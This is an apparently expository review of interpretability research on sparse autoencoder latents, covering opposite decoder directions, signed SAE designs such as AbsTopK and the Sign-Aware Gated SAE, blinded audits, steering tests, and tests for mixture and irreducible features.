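The critics attribute much of this to whitening, a transformation that Park and colleagues first apply to the unembedding vectors. Whitening rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, which pushes them toward right angles with one another. Suppose the token vectors were all at right angles to one another and had length 1. If we represent a category of three tokens by the average of their vectors, that average has a dot product of 1/3 with each member and with itself. The difference between a member and the average is therefore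 at right angles to the average, even if the tokens were grouped arbitrarily. Gemma-2B has far more tokens than its 2,048 dimensions, so this can hold only approximately.

In reply, Park accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines and added some. When the researchers paired specific concepts with randomly chosen general ones, the right angles disappeared. But we would expect this even for random vectors, because if two unrelated vectors a and b are perpendicular and equally long, a − b has a cosine similarity of −0.71 with b. The baseline shows that the vector for a true general concept overlaps with the vectors for its members, but an average of those vectors does so by construction. The baseline therefore doesn't resolve the point about made-up categories.

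*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) suggests that each side was partly right. Embeddings computed from word co-occurrence alone had the same near-right angles between general concepts and the differences. Shuffled vectors and shuffled pairings didn't have these angles, so high dimensions alone don't explain them. But since word statistics are enough to produce them, finding them in a language model isn't evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

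None of this shows whether exclusive categories point away from each other. Whitening pushes vectors toward right angles, so it could hide an opposition that exists in the model's own coordinates. The right angle between "joy" and "sadness" could come from the model or from the whitening.

### The study that seems to be missing

No published study seems to verify token by token which sparse latents exclude each other and report the cosine similarities of their decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues' Ising couplings would be a natural starting point, and such a study would require little extra work.

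Such a study couldn't rely on average cosine similarities, because a sparse latent may exclude thousands of others, but only one direction can be exactly opposite its own. If a latent excluded 5,000 others, with one exactly opposite it and the rest at right angles to it, the average cosine similarity would be −0.0002, even though the packing is perfect. Counting strongly opposed pairs would make more sense. The study could then test whether these pairs are more common among exclusive latents than among latents that fire equally often but occur together about as often as chance predicts.

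The study would also need to remove dead latents and check for splitting, tiling and absorption. These could add many exclusive pairs with positive cosine similarities, making a small number of opposed pairs hard to detect.

An SAE with the wrong number of active latents could create the opposite problem by giving anti-correlated latents negative components of each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest detecting this with the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, which was lowest in their toy models when the number of active latents was right. SynthSAEBench could serve as a control because its mutually exclusive sibling features are nearly at right angles to each other.

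The most informative pairs, in which at least one feature fires often, would also need the fewest tokens to test. If one latent fires on 5% of tokens and the other on 0.1%, a few million tokens would probably be enough to search a whole dictionary, even if the latents fire in bursts.

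## Tests of whether opposite directions are one variable or two features

Two opposite decoder directions can represent either one signed variable, such as pressure that is too high or too low, or two unrelated features. To tell which, researchers have built SAEs whose latents can go negative, compared the meanings of the two directions, and changed activations to see how the output responds.

### What each reading predicts

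| | One signed variable | Two packed features |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the two ends | Opposite | Usually unrelated |
| Values near zero | A middling amount of one quantity | Both features absent |
| Firing | Can be far from zero on every token | Near zero on most tokens, if the features are rare |
| Moving from one end to the other | Reverses the effect on the output | Removes one feature's effect, then adds the other's |

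No row is decisive. A signed variable can be near zero on most tokens, just as two separate features can, since most texts have nothing to do with pressure. Interventions need particular care. A network's output changes almost linearly over short distances, so reversing a small enough step along any direction reverses its effect, whatever the direction represents. The two readings predict different results only for steps large enough to cross zero and reach the other end.

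### Keeping the largest values of either sign

The simplest signed SAE is the AbsTopK design by Zhu and colleagues, which keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. If the encoder produces 5, −4, 3 and −1 and k is 2, a TopK SAE keeps 5 and 3, while AbsTopK keeps 5 and −4. One latent can then represent both halves of a concept. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

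In tests on two layers from each of four language models, AbsTopK SAEs usually reconstructed the activations better than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs did. AbsTopK also scored highest on all eight layers in spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when it should predict a profession. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, for example, AbsTopK scored 0.35, JumpReLU 0.28 and TopK 0.26.

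In another test, they steered models toward safer behavior and checked how much general knowledge survived.

| Steering method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 17.0 |
| TopK latent | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| JumpReLU latent | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| AbsTopK latent | 75.9 | 81.3 |
| Difference in means | 75.8 | 80.6 |

(Scores for layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, from Zhu and colleagues. Higher is better. The last method uses the difference between the average activations of two labeled sets of examples.)

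The gains are modest, and they don't show what the latents represent, because a latent that held two unrelated features would also save space and steer in both directions.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) tested AbsTopK independently in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, with less favorable results. On artificial data made from 4,096 directions with positive and negative values, AbsTopK had a 29% lower reconstruction error than a TopK SAE of the same size, as we would expect when TopK needs two latents per direction. But its error was 7% higher on activations from Pythia-160M (0.177 against 0.166) and 8% higher on a vision model. It also did worse on spurious correlation removal (0.330 against 0.381).

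Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues. They also point out that the removal test sets latents to zero, which may favor TopK because a zero in TopK clearly means "absent". AbsTopK did have one advantage on Pythia, where its dictionaries were more alike across training runs. The average cosine similarity between matched directions was 0.873, compared with 0.813 for TopK.

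One AbsTopK latent could replace two ordinary ones whether opposite directions represent a single signed variable or an antipodal pair of features. If Pythia-160M used most of its axes in both directions, AbsTopK should therefore have improved reconstruction clearly, but it did not. This result fits the scarcity of opposite pairs among sparse latents in Gemma Scope, although one training recipe on one language model is limited evidence.

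### A gate with two thresholds

Wieciech and colleagues built their Sign-Aware Gated SAE on the Gated SAE, a design that decides separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Their latent works in three steps:

1. It takes the dot product of its decoder direction with the activation vector, after subtracting the decoder's bias. The result, t, is the activation's position along the latent's line.
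2. It rescales and shifts t to get a gate value. If this is above a learned positive threshold, the latent fires with a positive sign. If it is below a learned negative threshold, the latent fires with a negative sign. Between the two thresholds lies a dead zone, where the latent outputs zero.
3. If the latent fires, its strength is a learned multiple of t plus a small offset. The thresholds don't reduce this strength, so the latent avoids the shrinkage that a penalty on the latents causes.

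The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate. The gate learns when to open from a second reconstruction, made from the gate values alone. Without this reconstruction, only about two latents fired per token and 98% never fired. Separate scales for the positive and negative sides made almost no difference, so Wieciech and colleagues recommend a symmetric version.

The design works when the data contain signed variables. In a test with 128 planted axes in 512 dimensions, 128 signed latents reached a reconstruction error of 0.00996. An ordinary Gated SAE needed 256 latents to match that, and with 128 its error was 0.0130.

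How much room should signed latents save? Suppose the data have N features, and a fraction p of them belong to exactly opposite pairs. An ordinary SAE needs N latents, so its width H equals N. A signed SAE needs one latent for each of the pN/2 pairs and one for each of the (1 − p)N other features:

H± = (1 − p)N + pN/2 = H(1 − p/2)

At p = 0.1, this reduces 32,768 latents to about 31,130, and the width halves only at p = 1. Each signed latent has three extra parameters, compared with the 2,048 numbers in its decoder direction, so the design saves parameters overall once p exceeds 6/(2,048 + 3), or about 0.29%. The formula is the same whether a pair consists of two features or the two halves of one variable.

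### Trials at half width

Wieciech and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, two small open language models. In each model they used three kinds of activations from a middle layer: the outputs of attention and of the MLP (the block of neurons that follows it), and the residual stream, the running total of such outputs. They compared signed SAEs with 16,384 latents to ordinary Gated SAEs with 32,768, at an average of 64 active latents per token.

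| Activations | Difference in R² | Difference in share of dead latents | Signed latents usable on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.016 | −0.735 | 0.283 |
| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | −0.349 | 0.141 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | −0.543 | 0.481 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.022 | −0.820 | 0.767 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.007 | −0.622 | 0.322 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.413 | 0.082 |

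(Signed SAE minus ordinary SAE, from Wieciech and colleagues. R² is the share of variance that the SAE reconstructs.)

An SAE with half as many signed latents did about as well as an ordinary SAE. But on Pythia's MLP output, about 74% of the ordinary SAE's latents never fired, which left roughly 8,600 in use, while almost all the signed latents fired. The half-width SAE therefore had nearly twice as many working latents, so we can't use the width formula to conclude from this result that nearly all features come in opposite pairs.

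Allowing negative values doesn't by itself explain the signed gate's improvement either. On the same activations, full-width SAEs reached an R² of 0.741 with the signed gate, 0.711 with the ordinary gate and 0.666 with AbsTopK, which also allows negative values.

### What the share of two-sided latents measures

The last column of the table gives the share of latents that fired on at least 32 tokens with each sign and varied enough to calibrate. Across all the signed SAEs, including those with 32,768 latents, this share ranged from 3.9% to 76.7%, far above the 0.29% needed to save parameters. The lowest share came from the full-width SAE for SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, whose training was unstable. The half-width version reached 8.2%.

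Wieciech and colleagues warn that this share is neither a lower nor an upper bound on p. It overestimates p if the SAE puts unrelated features on the same latent, and underestimates p if the SAE fails to merge true pairs or if one side of a pair fires too rarely to count. In a toy test with 16 planted antipodal pairs in a plane, signed latents merged fewer than 5% of the pairs correctly once two pairs were active at the same time. Sixteen lines in two dimensions is an extreme case, but the test shows that merging can fail.

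The share of latents usable on both sides depends heavily on the SAE. On Pythia's MLP output, essentially all AbsTopK latents counted as usable this way, compared with 28% to 30% of the latents with a signed gate. The activations were the same, so at least one of these figures must be a poor estimate of how many two-sided lines the model has.

The 32-token threshold is also low. By a stricter measure, which requires a latent to use its two sides about equally, only 6% of the live half-width latents were two-sided on Pythia's MLP output, and 28% on SmolLM3-3B's.

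### Do the two ends have opposite meanings?

Wieciech and colleagues ran a blinded audit of 150 two-sided latents to test whether each one's opposite directions were one variable or two features. For each latent, they collected twelve passages in which it fired positively and twelve in which it fired negatively, and removed the signs and strengths of the activations. Two language models independently described each set of passages and then judged how the two sets were related. The audit also included several kinds of unlabeled controls.

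| Pairs of passage sets | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two sides of a signed gated latent | 64% |
| Two sides of an AbsTopK latent | 59% |
| Two Gated latents with nearly opposite directions | 63% |
| Two latents chosen at random | 65% |

(From Wieciech and colleagues.)

The judges reached a consensus on 135 signed latents and found an opposition in only 2 of them (1.5%). The rate for random pairs was 0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. One of the two opposed latents had concrete, countable nouns on one side and abstract plural nouns on the other.

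The paper's other examples look less like opposites. One latent fired positively on text about education-reform lobbying and negatively on text about media companies owned by Rupert Murdoch. Wieciech and colleagues picked these examples by hand and say they don't represent two-sided latents in general.

The audit is strong evidence that most two-sided latents are not familiar semantic axes. The antonym study on Gemma 2 2B also found no tendency for opposite meanings to have opposite directions. Together, these results suggest that cases like "pressure too high, pressure too low" are exceptions.

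But the audit could easily miss a signed variable without an obvious name. A direction that tracks the model's uncertainty or the position in a sentence, as some dense pairs in Gemma 2 do, would produce two sets of passages on unrelated topics. Only 36% of the signed latents had two sides that both judges found even partly interpretable, and the judges called two samples from the *same* side related in only 75% of cases.

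### Pushing a latent both ways

Wieciech and colleagues then tested how the latents affect the model's predictions. In texts where a latent was active, they set it to seven values between strongly negative and strongly positive, and recorded how the log-probability of every possible next token changed. Their sign-consistency score is minus the correlation between the changes at the two extremes. It is 1 if the extremes have opposite effects, and negative if their effects are similar.

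| What the researchers changed | Sign-consistency score |
|---|---|
| Signed gated latents, Pythia-1B | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| Signed gated latents, SmolLM3-3B | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Pairs of "opposite" Gated latents | −0.71 to −0.38 |
| Random directions | −0.49 to −0.35 |

(Averages for different activations, from Wieciech and colleagues.)

One signed latent therefore works as a two-way control, and intermediate settings mostly have intermediate effects. A high score doesn't establish that the latent is a single variable, however, because packed features could also score high. Suppose A and B are unrelated features that raise the probabilities of separate groups of tokens, and A is active. Pushing the latent in the positive direction raises the probabilities of A's tokens. Pushing it to the negative end lowers them and raises those of B's tokens. If these two changes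 are equally large, the score is 0.71.

The score can be higher still if the direction acts on the output directly. Apart from a rescaling step, token scores depend linearly on the final activation vector, so opposite changes to that vector have nearly opposite effects. Random directions have little direct effect, and their other effects are mostly damage that is similar in both directions. A high score therefore shows that a direction matters to the output, but not how many features lie along it. The latents in Bal's toy model likewise steered the features at both ends of a line, though each latent fired for only one of them.

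Wieciech and colleagues conclude that a pair of Gated latents does not implement one axis, but the negative scores for these pairs are puzzling. If two decoder directions are exactly opposite, raising the second latent moves the activations along the same line as giving a signed latent a negative value. The effects should then be similar for strengths in the same range.

The most likely explanation is that many of the pairs were not close enough to opposite. The researchers chose the best available matches in the dictionary, and even the best match can be poor. If so, the result is weak evidence about pairs with cosine similarities near −0.99, such as the most opposed pairs in Gemma Scope.

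Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained language models to describe an SAE latent after adding its decoder direction to their activations. Reversing the direction changed the meaning of the description in a corresponding way, so the negative side of an ordinary latent can mean something to a model even if no latent occupies it. This is only weak evidence that the original model uses that side, because a model trained to explain every vector will also produce an explanation for a reversed one.

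### Did the model or the SAE do the packing?

We would expect latents with two unrelated sides if the language model stored unrelated features in opposite directions. But an SAE could also create them by forcing features with quite different directions onto one latent.

Wieciech and colleagues calculate how much error this would cause. Take two equally common, mutually exclusive features whose directions have length 1 and cosine similarity c, where c is at most 0. The best shared line runs along the difference between the two directions and loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of each feature's squared length. This fraction is zero at c = −1, a quarter at c = −0.5, and half at c = 0. Merging features at right angles therefore causes a large error, but an SAE may still merge them if it has no latents to spare, and other active latents can repair part of the error.

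If a shortage of latents were the main cause of two-sided latents, doubling the dictionary should have made them much less common. Their share changed little in the three cases where nearly all latents were alive at both sizes. It went from 0.283 to 0.300 on Pythia's MLP output, from 0.481 to 0.439 on its residual stream, and from 0.767 to 0.707 on SmolLM3-3B's MLP output. This counts somewhat against a shortage as the main cause, although 32,768 latents may still be far too few for all of a model's features.

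Ordinary SAEs offer a cleaner comparison because each latent has its own decoder direction and nothing forces two of them to be opposite. In the audit, the two members of "opposite" Gated pairs were unrelated in 63% of cases. This would be good evidence that the model packs unrelated features into opposite directions if the pairs were close to opposite, but the steering results cast doubt on that.

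A more direct check would be to subtract what the other latents explain from the activations, then average the remainder separately over the tokens where a signed latent is positive and those where it is negative. The two averages should point in opposite directions if the model itself stores both features on one line, but not if the SAE merged them.

### Mixtures and irreducible features

In two or more dimensions, a statistical test can look for exclusive features without relying on what anything means. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, treat a feature as a function that assigns a point in a space of one or more dimensions to each input on which it is active. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of that space splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

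- The feature is *separable* if a and b are statistically independent. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The feature is a *mixture* if it combines two distributions that don't overlap, and b is constant in one of them. Their example is a set of dog breeds, each with its own direction, of which only one can be active.

If neither split is possible, the feature is irreducible. Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature f comes to being a mixture:

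M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

In two dimensions, this means placing a narrow strip over the cloud of points to cover as many of them as possible. The vector v sets the strip's angle, c sets its position, and ε, which is 0.1 in the experiments, sets its width relative to how far the points lie from the strip's center line. A high score means that many points lie on one line, as they would if a lower-dimensional feature were often active alone. A separability index measures how much information a and b share under the rotation that makes them most independent.

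For two antipodal pairs at right angles, with one of four equally common features active at a time, the mixture index is at least 0.5, because a strip along either axis covers two of the features. For points spread evenly around a circle, the best strip runs along the edge and covers about 22% of the points. The test can therefore distinguish the cross found in toy models from a circular variable. It doesn't apply to a single antipodal pair, because a line has no second dimension to split off.

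Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of GPT-2 SAEs into 1,000 clusters by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. For each cluster, they reconstructed the activations from its latents alone and computed both indices in several planes. They ranked the clusters by how irreducible they looked. Days of the week ranked 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th, and months 28th, and all three formed circles in the right order. Months ranked 105th when the indices were combined differently. Because the method groups latents with similar directions, it would tend to put the two members of an isolated opposite pair in different clusters.

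Features with a low mixture index can still be mutually exclusive. The days of the week are mutually exclusive, and if each day were a single fixed point, the seven would meet the strict definition of a mixture, because a line through any two contains no others. Their index is low only because no narrow strip covers many of them. Seven unrelated, mutually exclusive features would have the same index if they were spaced around a circle, as in Gurnee and colleagues' construction for n-grams.

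Interventions provide the missing evidence. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar month questions correctly, while Llama answered 29 and 143. They then moved the activations to another day's place on the circle and replaced the part of the activations outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those for the other day.

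They also moved the activations to points on and off the circle that no weekday occupies. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day. When the text referred to "very early" or "very late" on a given day, the activations shifted along the circle toward the day before or the day after. Unrelated features that shared a plane would not be expected to fall in any particular order, and the space between two of them would have no meaning. The days of the week are therefore mutually exclusive values of one variable.
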